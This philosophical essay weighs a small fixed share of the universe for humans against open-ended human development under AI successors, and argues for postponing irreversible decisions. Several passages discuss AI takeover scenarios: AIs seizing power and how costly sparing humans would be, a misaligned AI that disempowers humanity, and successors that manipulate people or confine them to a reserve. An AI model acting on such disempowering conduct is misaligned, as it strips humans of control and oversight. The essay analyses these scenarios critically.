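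The choice of formula therefore changes the answer enormously, and Hong doesn't claim to know which is right. He also admits that the theory can favour adding one moderately happy person to a small royal elite over doubling the well-being of a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. But at Bostrom's ratio of 10¹⁵ to one, even the square-root version would leave humanity with hundreds of thousands of stars. It also sets humanity's share as a proportion, so the amount would grow as successors brought more of the universe into use.

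### The cost of a level and the cost of growth

The efficiency argument treats every extra unit of resources for humans as a loss, but it matters whether the total loss has a limit. If humans are owed a fixed amount, even a very large one, successors can work out how much they will give up and plan around it. They can't do this if humans have a claim to unlimited growth, because humans could always ask for more.

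A level also becomes easier to afford as the economy grows. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) calculate that 5 percent of world output could give everyone $40,000 a year if the economy were 50 to 75 times larger. They argue that with resources this abundant, the most important thing is to ensure that generosity doesn't fall to zero. They call this "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity. The table applies the arithmetic behind policy C to several fixed claims, assuming eight billion people and four billion galaxies.

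| Human claim | Amount | Greatest possible loss of total well-being |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present energy use | A tiny part of one star's output | 1 part in 2 × 10³³ |
| The Sun | One star | 1 part in 10²⁰ |
| A quadrillionth for each person | 32,000 galaxies | 0.0008% |
| Policy C | 400,000 galaxies | 0.01% |
| A tenth of everything | 400 million galaxies | 10% |

Steady growth looks harmless for a very long time and then becomes ruinous. Going from present energy use to 0.01 percent of the reachable universe would take about 97 doublings, and about 13 more would use up the rest. Physical limits would slow this growth long before then, because at about 1 percent a year, a spreading population would approach the speed of light within a few hundred light years, according to *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial* (2018).

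Successors therefore have a good reason to refuse humans an unlimited claim to matter and energy, but a much weaker reason to freeze the human share where it is now. Capping that share after 60 or even 97 doublings would protect nearly everything they care about.

The larger claims in the table still mean a very large loss if we count lives instead of fractions. But anyone who finds that loss decisive should also object to the energy that humans use today, and would end up much closer to Shiller's position than to a static reserve.

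### People who already exist

One reply to the argument is that nobody owes anything to beings who may never exist. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people." On this person-affecting view, nobody has a duty to create super-beneficiaries, and people may have a duty not to create them if doing so would harm those already alive.

Shulman and Bostrom reply that a strict version of this view would give us no reason to protect future generations from climate change. According to the online critique, they conflate two ideas, since someone can think that creating happy people is neutral and still think it matters how well off future people are. Hong finds that weaker person-affecting views are compatible with replacing humanity, while stronger ones imply only that replacement makes the world neither better nor worse.

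Shulman and Bostrom add that these complications disappear once super-beneficiaries exist. This seems too quick, because successors would probably use most distant galaxies to create new minds, which would still be merely possible. A person-affecting view mainly supports better and longer lives for those who already exist. It would give weight to existing successors who wanted to live longer or think faster, but not to the trillions they might create. It would be just as unhelpful to humans who wanted to fill a galaxy with their descendants.

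### Rights and special ties

Many moral theories hold that people may keep what is theirs, and that taking it from them would be wrong, even if someone else would benefit more from it. This suggests a reason to fix the human share at its present size. Humans would keep what they own, and everything that nobody owns would go wherever it did the most good. This argument is probably a better defence of a static reserve than efficiency alone, but it assumes that humans have no claim to unowned stars, which successors don't own either, at least at first.

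Ordinary principles of fairness could also leave humans worse off. Suppose a government pays the same basic income to every human and every digital mind. If the digital minds multiply fast enough, the payment could fall below what a human needs to survive. According to the online critique, though, equal treatment doesn't require equal payments, since many countries give disabled people extra support without treating anyone else unfairly. Shulman and Bostrom make a similar point about groups that societies protect at considerable expense, including the elderly and "the British Royal Family".

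They also think a society might fairly limit how fast digital minds reproduce. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely step in, perhaps by requiring parents to set aside enough money for each child. Such a rule would apply to humans too. It would weaken a human claim to ever more territory for a growing population, but it wouldn't justify keeping the existing population poor.

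Humans might instead appeal to special ties. States usually do more for their own citizens than for needier foreigners, and most people accept this. But digital minds could be our colleagues and advisers, and we might have closer ties to them than to distant human strangers. The appeal is also risky because successors in control of the world could use the same principle to favour one another. Theories that base fair shares on bargaining power would be even worse for humans, because they would have very little bargaining power.

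Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have often defended their own group's privileges in ways that others later found indefensible. They ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. Some differences in treatment would be fair, because a digital mind may have very different needs, but being made of silicon isn't enough by itself to justify them.

Successors should be wary of this argument too, because colonial governments often justified seizing land by claiming that settlers would make better use of it. Super-beneficiaries might really make better use of the stars, but if they also decided who got the stars, they would be judging their own case.

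## The case that humans are owed open-ended development

The case for open-ended development opposes the efficiency argument by considering what humans would give up by living forever under a fixed limit. It starts from the idea of an existential catastrophe. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom uses the term to cover not only extinction but also any "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life for desirable development. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord explains lost potential as getting locked into a bad set of futures, some of which still contain people and a working civilization. On either account, an existential catastrophe could happen without killing anyone.

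### Permanent stagnation

Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as one class of existential catastrophe. Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, meaning capabilities close to the physical maximum in economic productivity and control over nature. Progress might level off above where it is today but far below what was possible. A static reserve seems to fit this description. Its inhabitants could never use more than about one part in 20 trillion of the Sun's output, and greater efficiency would only partly make up for the shortfall.

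Whether this is an existential catastrophe depends on whose potential counts. Successors are intelligent life that began on Earth, and they might reach technological maturity even if humans never did. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord's explanation that "humanity" in the definition does not exclude successors to *Homo sapiens*. Greaves (2023) goes further in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, saying that if AI replaced humans as the dominant species, that need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the AI was also intelligent and sentient.

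*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a misaligned AI that disempowers humanity but conserves the species as people have conserved giant pandas, and it counts this as an existential catastrophe. But the AI in that example also creates a future of almost no value, and the verdict might well be different if the successors had good lives. A static reserve is therefore a clear case of lost potential only for someone who counts humanity's prospects separately or doubts that successors' lives are worth much.

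Even if we count them separately, we still need to define potential. If it meant the best future that remains possible, a static reserve would destroy no potential so long as successors might conceivably change their minds. Greaves rejects this definition with the example of a global dictatorship that has about a 1 percent chance of falling. The takeover would be a catastrophe despite that chance, so Greaves treats potential as expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. By this standard, a clause that let successors enlarge the reserve if they chose would restore potential only to the extent that they were likely to do so.

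The size of the loss also depends on what kind of development is desirable, as *Existential risk is badly named* points out. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people, with freedom, peace and continuing scientific progress, and judges that it would intuitively have at least a significant fraction of the value of the best possible future. Anyone who agrees will not think humanity needs billions of galaxies. But a reserve at today's scale could not support this utopia unless people used energy far more efficiently. A hundred billion people sharing present energy use would have 190 watts each, about twice what a human body gets from food. People in this utopia are also free to live beyond Earth.

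A loss can be well short of catastrophic and still outweigh a gain in safety. In another example from the same paper, a world government would remove a 1 percent risk of extinction but permanently make civilization 5 percent less valuable. Expected value would fall from 99 percent of civilization's full value to 95 percent, so the extra safety isn't worth the loss. Humans offered a static reserve in return for guaranteed survival could reason the same way, and accept only if the offer reduced the risk of extinction by more than the fraction of value they gave up. Even if they accepted, the offer might be unfair, because people under threat often have good reason to accept less than they are entitled to.

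### From a loss to a debt

None of this yet shows that anyone owes humans more. If cosmic expansion had already carried every other galaxy out of reach, humanity would face a low limit on its development, but no one would be responsible for it. To show that humans are owed more, we need a further premise about how the limit arose or who maintains it.

Successors may take what humans would otherwise have had. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* provides most of the premises for this argument. Humanity is the only known intelligent species in a position to claim the reachable galaxies, and it could end up with far more of them if it waited, perhaps for as little as 1,000 years, before creating superintelligence. Creating a rival sooner doesn't add to the total, because a mature civilization spreading from Earth would have the same capabilities however well humans fared within it. Humanity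 might not last 1,000 years, but according to the essay, almost all the dangers on that timescale are of our own making, and a world capable of holding back AI could probably deal with those too.

People alive today might still prefer the smaller share, since early AI could bring them medicine that they would otherwise die waiting for. The essay suggests cryonics, which means preserving people at very low temperatures in the hope that future technology can revive them, but one reader doubts that the revived person would be the same person. So the living and their descendants may have conflicting claims.

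The essay addresses its argument to people deciding whether to build AI, and the argument is stronger against them than against successors, who had no say in their own creation. Successors might still hold something that others wrongly gave away, as an innocent heir can hold a stolen painting. But this comparison assumes that humanity owned the galaxies, when it had never reached any beyond its own.

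Another argument doesn't depend on ownership. Most people think it is wrong to confine a competent adult for life, even in a pleasant house and garden. If the same applies to whole populations, successors who turned back human ships would wrong the people aboard, whether or not those people had any claim to their destination. Bans on enhancement or research would be wrong for similar reasons. This argument supports a freedom to leave, but it doesn't oblige successors to keep any place vacant for humans, and it has little bearing on living standards.

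### How far a person can grow

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* also argues for a larger share, though it expects life within a small one to be excellent. Successors could even leave some problems unsolved so that people still had worthwhile challenges.

The essay objects to the limit on growth. Computation takes matter, so the size of the human share would limit how far a human could grow toward the strongest successors. A larger share would help less once it extended past one star, because signals would take years to travel between the parts of a mind spread across several.

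Suppose one person doubled their energy use every century, starting from the present average. After about 33 doublings, or 3,300 years, they would need as much energy as all of humanity uses today, which would leave none for anyone else in a reserve of that size. The Sun's whole output could sustain the same growth for about 7,700 years. In a fixed reserve, anyone whose energy use keeps growing must eventually take energy from others. An expanding society can avoid this for as long as it keeps expanding.

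Successors would not have to honour every wish for more. *Beyond Existential Risk* notes that a person who wants to be the richest in existence will stop wanting more wealth once they are, but that if many people want this, their collective wants have no limit. No amount of territory could satisfy them all. A wish to understand more or think more clearly seems a better basis for a claim to open-ended development, because it doesn't require outdoing anyone.

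This argument applies most to enhancement and expansion. It supports scientific progress only where a discovery would require minds or instruments too large for the reserve. It also gives people little reason to worry about their living standards, at least until the stars burn out.

### Resources and length of life

A related argument is that people with a smaller share of space would die earlier, because thinking uses energy and a smaller stock of energy runs out sooner. It emerged in July 2026 as an objection to *AI 2040*, in which the AI Futures Project recommends that governments delay superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario's epilogue, people can trade their claims to space, so wealth from before the transition turns into permanent ownership of galaxies. Those who end up with less are still rich by today's standards, but according to the objection they lose years of life as well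 as luxuries.

The objection was about rich and poor humans, but the reasoning also applies to humans and successors. If a population has a stock of usable energy *E*, and *N* minds each use power *p*, the stock will last for a time

*T* = *E* / (*N* × *p*).

With the same number of minds living at the same rate, a thousandth of the energy gives a thousandth of the time.

*Beyond Existential Risk* gives the desire to live as long as possible as an example of a self-interested preference whose satisfaction might be roughly proportional to resources. Such preferences are a problem for Shulman and Bostrom's suggestion that humans would get most of what they want from 0.01 percent of all resources.

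On this argument, particular people also have a complaint. Someone who dies after a million years, when there was enough energy for a billion, has lost years they could have lived. "Humanity's potential", by contrast, belongs to nobody in particular, and most of those who would benefit from it do not exist yet.

The seriousness of the complaint depends on how much energy the reserve would have. Fusing all the hydrogen in the Sun would release roughly 10⁴⁵ joules, which could supply humanity at its present rate of use for more than 10²⁴ years, about a hundred trillion times the age of the universe. That would take only one star's worth of stored fuel, out of some 4 × 10²⁰ stars within reach. A reserve that had only the sunlight falling on Earth would last a few billion years at most. Humans who want long lives should therefore care more about a guaranteed supply of energy than about the size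 of their territory.

They should also care how many minds share it. On Bostrom's estimate of 10²⁵ minds for each star, each successor would have about 38 watts. Each human in a static reserve would have about 60 times as much as a successor, and if eight billion humans had a star to themselves, each would have about 10¹⁵ times as much as a successor. So a population with a tiny share of the universe could be the richest per head, and might live the longest. The comparison would be reversed if successors preferred a few giant minds.

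Long life would probably require some growth too. A brain of fixed size can hold only so many memories, so someone who lived for a million years with one would have to forget nearly everything that had happened to them. A claim to a very long life that a person can remember is therefore partly a claim to enhancement.

A more immediate concern is living standards. Famine and plague no longer kill many people in rich countries, but some still die because they can't afford medicine or a home. Similarly, a reserve that looks generous by 2026 standards might have too little energy for treatments that successors know how to provide.

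### Free within limits, or shaped by keepers

Two populations could have the same share of the universe and live very differently. People in the first can't reach the stars, but they decide their own future through argument and experiment. In the second, AI successors adjust the schools, the entertainment and perhaps people's brains until humans turn out the way the successors want. The second population has lost the ability to direct its own development, and a larger share of the universe wouldn't restore it.

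*Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, an online essay, proposes a way to tell the two apart. It argues that people can remain in control of their decisions even if something else predicts those decisions or carries them out, just as they can in a world that obeys physical laws. To find out what a person would legitimately decide, we should consider the many possible histories of their life in which nobody rewrites their brain. Some of these would contain no superintelligent AI, and in others the person would get only mild, unintrusive help with thinking. With too much help, the decisions would no longer be their own, so people would still have to do the hard work of deciding how to live.

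The comparison with physics is imperfect because a successor who controls people's options, unlike gravity, might have preferences about what they become. According to the republican tradition in political philosophy, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. On that view, unless humans in a reserve had rights that successors could not withdraw at will, they would be unfree however well the successors behaved.

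A reader of the essay raises the more practical problem that people who routinely defer to AI might never develop skills such as controlling their short-term urges. They would then have less control over their own lives, even though nobody had manipulated them.

A right not to be shaped in these ways would require almost no matter or energy from successors, so even someone who accepts the whole efficiency argument has little reason to refuse it. The right would protect people's freedom to improve themselves and do their own science, as far as their resources allowed, but it wouldn't entitle them to expand.

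### Progress without growth

In *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), the philosopher John Stuart Mill defended what he called the stationary state, a society in which capital and population no longer increase. Earlier economists had dreaded it, and Adam Smith had assumed that most people would be "pinched and stinted" in it. Mill thought it would, on the whole, be a considerable improvement on life as it was. He argued that the richest countries needed better distribution and slower population growth more than further production, and that much of the wealth people pursued gave them little pleasure except as a sign of being wealthy.

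Mill's central claim is that a stationary economy "implies no stationary state of human improvement." Culture and morals could advance as much as ever, and probably faster once people were no longer preoccupied with getting ahead. Invention would continue but would shorten the working day instead of enlarging fortunes. Mill also valued solitude and wild places, which endless growth would destroy.

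If Mill is right, people in a reserve with fixed resources could still have better lives and make scientific progress. His argument mainly counts against expansion, and it does not support a reserve that also froze how people live.

Mill hoped, however, that people would choose to stop growing long before necessity compelled them to, whereas in a static reserve their successors would force them to stop. He also made exceptions for poorer countries, where increased production was still important, and for any country that would otherwise fall dangerously far behind its neighbours. Successors who used the whole reachable universe would have more than 10³³ times as much energy as humans in a static reserve. By Mill's reasoning, that gap should alarm humans, although no share they are likely to get would make them safe by itself.

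Mill also had no reason to consider the argument from lifespan. Wealth beyond what a Victorian needed could buy more luxuries but not a second century of life, so it was easier to be content without it.

### Powerlessness today

A different reply is that most people already live under powers they don't control. One vote almost never decides an election, and if a worker leaves a job, someone else usually does it in much the same way. Few people have any part in developing the technologies that change their lives. Many people are still reasonably happy and find meaning in their families, friendships and hobbies, and few want to rule a galaxy. If distant humans already make the important decisions, it may not matter much to the average person when AIs start making them instead. Aristocrats lost most of their power because of the Industrial Revolution, but their descendants have better medicine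 and live more comfortably.

This is fairly persuasive about individual happiness, but less so about humanity's position as a whole. People with very little influence individually have had a lot collectively. Governments have needed their taxes and employers have needed their labour, so both have had some reason to keep them content, but AI successors might not need either the taxes or the labour.

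The example of the aristocrats also counts against a static reserve, because it suggests that people can do without control much more easily than without improvement. The aristocrats' descendants did well because the economy kept growing and they shared in the gains. If the new industrialists had permanently fixed aristocratic living standards and medicine at the level of 1800, the loss of power would have been a disaster for the aristocrats.

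Humans may therefore have a strong claim to better health, longer lives and new knowledge even if their claim to run the future is weak. They could also expand into space without threatening their successors' control, since just a billionth of the reachable galaxies would give them four galaxies.

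## The case for settling nothing permanent yet

Defenders of a small human share and defenders of a growing one disagree about long-debated questions, such as whether it is good to create more happy beings and whether humanity matters for its own sake. A fourth answer is that nobody should make a permanent decision until they understand those questions better.

### The long reflection and viatopia

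Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill developed this idea for a world in which humanity still controls its own future. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that humanity should first make its own destruction very unlikely, then spend a long time working out what kind of future would be best (the "long reflection"), and only then do anything irreversible on a large scale, such as settling other galaxies.

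Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, quotes estimates of how long the long reflection should last, from "centuries (or more)" to a million years. In interviews collected in MichaelA (2020), *Quotes about the long reflection*, MacAskill imagines ten billion people debating for 10,000 years and compares this with the time a person might spend thinking before choosing a career. If humanity lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is equivalent to seven hours in an eighty-year life.

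The main reason to wait is that people have often been confident and terribly wrong. MacAskill's example is Aristotle, a brilliant and morally serious philosopher who defended slavery. *For A Deep Reflection*, an online essay, points out that settlers who left for the stars a few hundred years ago might have taken slavery with them, and that settlers today might take factory farming. Subtler mistakes could matter as much. On one theory of population ethics, a population's value is its total well-being, so the best universe might contain enormous numbers of barely happy minds. On another, lives below some threshold of well-being make the world worse, so the same universe could be worse than an empty one.

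In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill presents the long reflection as one version of a broader idea. A viatopia is a temporary stage from which society is likely to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. Just as a teenager with no career in mind can still get a good education, a society can acquire things that would help it whatever it decided to aim for. MacAskill suggests material abundance, scientific knowledge and technology, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, the ability to gain from trade, and very low catastrophic risk. A viatopia would also need people who reflect on their values, debate in which better arguments tend to win, and a wide variety of futures that remain possible.

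A well-run static reserve could have abundance, science, peace, trade and safety. It would still fall short of a viatopia because, however long its residents debated the best future, they could not choose most of the possible futures.

MacAskill contrasts the search for a viatopia with solving the most urgent problems one at a time. A reader commenting on a forum copy of the essay, *what sort of post superintelligence society should we aim*, asks when the two approaches would recommend different things, since both favour wealth, science and safety. The two seem to differ on how to divide up space. Nobody needs distant galaxies this century, so someone who dealt only with urgent problems would have no reason to object if AI successors took them all.

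The same reader suggests that competitive markets, with the right taxes, might be enough for a good future. Another replies that a perfectly efficient market can leave one person rich and billions miserable, depending on who owns what to begin with. If successors owned nearly everything at the start, free trade alone would probably leave humans with very little.

### From advice to a claim

Humans living under successors could not follow the advice to wait, because they would have no power to delay anything. The argument instead implies that successors would owe it to humans not to permanently settle questions about humanity's future while humans are still thinking about them.

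Parents and doctors follow a similar rule when they postpone irreversible surgery until a child is old enough to decide, unless the child needs it sooner. Waiting is justified because the decision mostly affects the child and can be delayed, even if the child might not choose well. The analogy is weaker for distant galaxies because AI successors could use them too, so the case for waiting there depends on how much the successors would lose.

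Most kinds of human development could continue in the meantime. People can abandon a bad treatment or a mistaken theory, so medicine and science rarely close off other choices. Settling other star systems is much harder to undo. Enhancement falls in between. Someone can stop taking a drug that improves memory, but a person who has rewritten their own values may no longer want to change them back.

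The argument also applies to humans. If it is too early for successors to decide that humans may never leave the Solar System, it is also too early for humans to claim a million galaxies forever.

### What waiting is worth

Economists and decision theorists have a standard way to calculate the value of keeping a choice open. Suppose *a* is the option someone chooses, *s* is the unknown fact that determines how good each option is, and *v*(*a*, *s*) is the resulting value. Someone who must decide now can only pick the option with the best average. Someone who learns *s* first can pick the best option in each case. The option value is the difference:

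option value = E[maxₐ *v*(*a*, *s*)] − maxₐ E[*v*(*a*, *s*)],

where E means the average over the possible values of *s*, weighted by their probabilities. This can never be negative, because people who learn something can always ignore it.

For example, suppose a static reserve is certain to be worth 100, while open-ended development is equally likely to be worth 300 or 20. The bad outcome might occur, perhaps, because humans spread some terrible practice across the galaxy. Anyone who has to decide now should choose development, which is worth 160 on average. Anyone who can first find out how development would go will choose it when it is worth 300 and the reserve when it isn't, for an average of 200. Waiting is therefore worth up to 40, minus whatever is lost by delaying.

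All of this gain comes from the half of cases in which waiting prevents a loss of 80. If the bad outcome were worth 90 instead of 20, waiting would be worth only 5. If the reserve were worth 160, making the two choices look equally good in advance, waiting would be worth 70. Waiting is therefore worth the most to people who feel torn between a reserve and open-ended development, and little to people who are already nearly sure.

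The example also assumes that reflection always leads to the right answer. If it does so only with probability *q*, reflecting and acting on the result is worth 60 + 140*q*. When reflection is right 90 percent of the time, waiting is worth 26. Below about 71 percent, waiting is worth nothing, because people would do better to choose development whatever they concluded.

The philosopher Lukas Gloor, in an article that MichaelA quotes, thinks people often exaggerate option value, the benefit of leaving choices open for wiser descendants. If wise and careful people are going to control the future, the worst outcomes are already unlikely, and the main danger is that nobody like that will be in charge. A right to expand raises the same problem. It might be worse than no right at all if humanity had become cruel or reckless, so successors would have good reason to care about how humans reflect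 as well as whether they get the chance to.

### What waiting costs

The longer the delay, the more galaxies cosmic expansion carries out of reach. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord calculates that the volume anyone starting from Earth could affect shrinks by about one part in five billion each year. The table shows the loss at that rate for several possible delays.

| Delay | What might take that long | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
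| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | Sparing humans during industrial expansion | 1 in 5 billion |
| 1,000 years | A short reflection | 1 in 5 million |
| 10,000 years | MacAskill's ten billion debaters | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 million years | The longest proposed reflection | 1 in 5,000 |
| 50 million years | No proposal | 1 in 100 |
| 1 billion years | No proposal | 1 in 5 |

About three galaxies become unreachable each year, so a 10,000-year pause would lose about 30,000 of them. That is a huge number, but Ord thinks the fraction of reachable galaxies lost is what matters for most purposes, and a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it improved what civilization did with each galaxy by even one part in five billion. Delay also wastes starlight. The Sun has about five billion years left, so a year's delay wastes a similar fraction of its remaining output.

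In the worked example, waiting is worthwhile until a fifth of the total, 40 out of 200, has been lost. If value is proportional to the number of galaxies, losing that much would take about a billion years, and 10,000 years of reflection would lose 0.0004 out of 200. These figures, like Ord's count of galaxies, assume that cosmic expansion will keep accelerating.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that if AIs seized power, sparing humans would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. It estimates that the AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Ord's rate gives a similar figure, a fifth of a billionth for a full year. However, these estimates cover only the delay from keeping people alive. A 10,000-year pause would lose about two millionths, which is still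 tiny but thousands of times more.

Successors might not be so patient. If they valued each year 1 percent less than the one before, a delay of about 22 years would lose them a fifth of the total value, which is the most they should accept under the example's numbers. Redwood Research also mentions AIs that compete in a massive industrial race and can't coordinate. Any AI that held back for humanity's sake could lose a substantial share of its resources to the others.

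Successors could avoid most of the loss from delay by expanding at once and leaving some territory empty. The most distant galaxies go out of reach first, so successors could hurry to those and leave some of the nearer ones, which will stay within reach for billions of years. Leaving 0.01 percent of everything unused for 10,000 years would lose about as much as having everyone wait one year. This would protect humanity's options, but it would do much less to prevent moral mistakes, because successors would already have committed the other 99.99 percent to whatever they valued at the start.

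### An option that others can take away

Humans could be free to change themselves and still lose the option to expand, because successors could use up the resources first. *How to Make the Future Better* explains how this could happen without violence. Whoever first captured the Sun's output would have so much more energy than anyone on Earth that they could outgrow everyone else. If successors did this while humans spent 10,000 years reflecting on one planet, humans might reach a very good conclusion but lack the space and resources to act on it.

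To include this risk in the worked example, suppose the territory is still available after the reflection with probability *p*, and that otherwise humans are left with the static reserve. Waiting is then worth 100 + 100*p*, which is better than the 160 from immediate development only if *p* is above 60 percent. People who can still choose development should therefore not give it up for a vague promise that they can have it later.

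Successors who want humans to wait for territory would have to make their promise to release it credible, perhaps by releasing it in stages. *How to make the future better* recommends that governments delay large-scale use of space resources and make new rules about them explicitly temporary. Governments can do this more easily before anyone has a valuable claim to defend.

### Whether a long reflection could work

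Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, argues that humanity couldn't reach a safe period of reflection without first making the decisions it was supposed to reflect on. For example, ending the danger of nuclear war might take a world government, and people might need enhanced minds to reflect well or much longer lives to have a personal stake in the outcome. Stocker also expects any pause to break down. Whoever broke it first could claim the galaxy, and the more likely a break seemed, the less reason anyone would have to keep waiting. Preventing a break might take an authoritarian government.

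Hanson is even more pessimistic. He thinks many small changes in how people live add up, within a few decades, to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would require a far more intrusive world government than preventing a few specific disasters.

These objections are serious for a pause that humans run themselves, but weaker for the claim against successors. If successors hold most of the power, who governs is already settled, whether or not humans like the answer. Successors who could confine humans to a reserve forever could presumably also keep some galaxies empty for 10,000 years, though a crowd of competing successors might be able to do neither. The pause also wouldn't need to stop ordinary social change. It could cover a short list of acts, such as launching settlement ships, which are much easier to define and police than culture.

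Stocker also asks how anyone could expect 500 generations to sacrifice their own interests for people further from them in time than we are from the builders of the pyramids. The answer depends on what those generations would have to give up. A period of reflection that banned new medicine would be indefensible. But most people would lose little if it let life in the Solar System keep improving and only ruled out settling other galaxies, since even light takes 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy.

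Another worry is that a pause would make people worse at thinking. *the long reflection as the great stagnation*, an online essay, argues that trade, engineering and war punish people who misunderstand the world. Without such pressures, the ideas that spread might be those that are fun to believe or bring status. Without growth, people could gain only at each other's expense, and they would use moral arguments as weapons. The essay cites Japan, which it says produced no great advance during two centuries of near-isolation. This is too harsh, because the Japanese surgeon Hanaoka Seishū operated under general anaesthesia in 1804, about forty years before surgeons in the West did.

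The essay concludes that people should reflect while they grow and expand, not beforehand. This is a good reason to let economic life and science continue during a pause, and an even better argument against a static reserve, whose residents would forever have fixed resources and little outside pressure.

Ord now describes the long reflection in a way that avoids some of these problems. Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, argues that humanity's main problem is its flawed judgment, which more time to think would not necessarily fix. In a comment on the essay, Ord largely agrees, and describes the long reflection as a continuation of the messy process by which philosophy, politics, religion and civil society have improved morality over thousands of years. He would be cautious about formalizing this process, because a formal procedure might get stuck. On this account, the long reflection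 is already under way, and successors owe it to humanity not to cut it short.

### How a pause would end

A temporary pause could easily become permanent. Hanson predicts that people would get used to a static world and come to think of it as ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it in place forever. Humans would then effectively have a static reserve. In the worked example, they would do better to choose open-ended development at once if the chance of the pause becoming permanent were above 40 percent.

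The outcome if nobody ever agreed would affect each side's incentive to settle. If the reserve became permanent by default, successors who wanted the empty territory would benefit from endless debate, and might encourage it. If all the territory went to humans, the humans who wanted to expand would have a reason to stall. It might be best to give humans part of it, so that neither side would gain much from delay.

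Stocker doubts that there is a single answer. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Stocker argues that some good ways of life are incompatible. For example, no city could fully have both the broad political participation of Athens and the strict collective discipline of Sparta.

If this is right, the reflection could end in a division instead of a consensus. In an interview that MichaelA collects, MacAskill imagines giving each of ten billion people an equal share of the universe and letting them trade. He guesses that each might get a thousand galaxies, though Ord's count of galaxies would give each person about two. Permanent disagreement among humans is a reason not to freeze the human share at its present size, because people who want to live in incompatible ways need space to do so.

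### Who should do the reflecting

Successors might be able to finish humanity's reflection almost immediately. *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that AI-assisted reflection might eventually make much more progress in a few years than humans could in 1,000. Stocker cites an estimate that all human thought in history amounts to about 10³⁶ operations, which a planet-sized computer could perform in a millionth of a second. If successors can think this fast, and better than we do, it may seem absurd for them to wait 10,000 years for our opinion.

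MacAskill thinks it would be reckless to tell AIs to work out what is right and then do it. In the interviews, he proposes that AIs supply arguments, and perhaps new kinds of moral experience, while humans make the final judgments. People might hand over more of these judgments over time.

A human veto over every question is hard to defend. Dai lists many human flaws, including overconfidence, a preoccupation with status and a weakness for flattery and plausible-sounding philosophy. On an abstract question, such as how to compare populations of different sizes, successors who lacked these flaws would probably do better without a human veto.

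People have authority over how they live, even when others know more. A doctor may understand a disease far better than the patient, but a competent patient can still refuse treatment. Similarly, successors might correctly predict that people would be happier with altered memories and still have no right to alter those memories without consent. This authority doesn't extend to dividing the galaxies, because humans and successors both have a stake in that and neither should decide alone.

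Humans may also have moral evidence that outsiders lack. A reader of Dai's essay argues that we have ethical data only about what we have experienced, so our judgments become less reliable as we imagine stranger lives. The reader's example is a student who is certain they want to be a doctor, trains for ten years and hates the job within a month. People may not know whether they value living for a thousand years, or living among other stars, until some of them have tried it. A static reserve would prevent many of these experiments.

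If successors simulated the experiments instead, any simulation accurate enough to show how a person would feel might itself be a person. Successors would then be trying out lives on people who had never agreed to it.

Human disagreement could also be useful. In the interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), MacAskill argues that any single actor with total power would probably have mistaken values even after reflecting, and that people reflect better when others push back. Successors descended from one system might share the same blind spots. Humans would be weak critics of much more intelligent beings, but they might not share those blind spots because they would have a different history.

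Human reflection could add any of this only if successors didn't control its outcome. Beings far more persuasive than humans could probably talk people into almost anything. If they did, they would learn nothing from the human verdict, and people would have very little real authority over their own lives.

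## Whether physical limits would end human growth anyway

Waiting for better moral judgment is only worthwhile if humans would still have room to grow afterwards. A defender of the static reserve could answer that physical limits will soon end human growth whatever anyone decides, so people would lose very little under a permanent ceiling. The claim about physical limits is true of one kind of growth, the steady percentage growth in energy use that humanity has kept up since the Industrial Revolution.

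### How long steady growth could last

Murphy (2022), in *Limits to economic growth*, considers what would happen if energy use kept rising by 2.3 percent a year. This is close to the average over the past century, and it multiplies energy use by ten every hundred years. Starting from the present *P*₀ of about 2 × 10¹³ watts, humanity would need power *P* after

*t* = 100 × log₁₀(*P* / *P*₀) years.

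Murphy doesn't offer this as a forecast, and notes that growth seems to have been slowing for fifty years. The table adds a slower rate and a much faster one of 15 percent. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) gives 15 percent as the growth rate of AI's electricity demand in recent years.

| Limit | Power in watts | Years at 1% | Years at 2.3% | Years at 15% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
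| Sunlight that Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 870 | 380 | 60 |
| Whole output of the Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 3,100 | 1,330 | 200 |
| Speed of light | Depends on the growth rate | 4,400 | 1,800 | 240 |
| Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ | 5,600 | 2,430 | 370 |

Humanity could not keep growing at 2.3 percent a year for 2,430 years. By then it would need the whole Milky Way, which is about 100,000 light years across, and ships that left today could have travelled at most 2,430 light years.

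The trouble starts earlier than that. A civilization that lives on starlight has to keep adding stars, and the number of stars inside a sphere grows with the cube of its radius *X*. For energy use to grow at a rate *r*, the radius must grow at *r*/3, so the edge has to move outwards at a speed of *rX*/3. This reaches the speed of light *c* when

*X* = 3*c*/*r*,

or 130 light years at 2.3 percent growth. Nachtrieb and Smith's formula implies that this would happen after about 1,800 years. A more generous calculation lets ships leave in every direction today, at the speed of light, and capture the full output of every star the moment they reach it. Even if every star were as bright as the Sun, which few are, demand would overtake supply after about 2,150 years.

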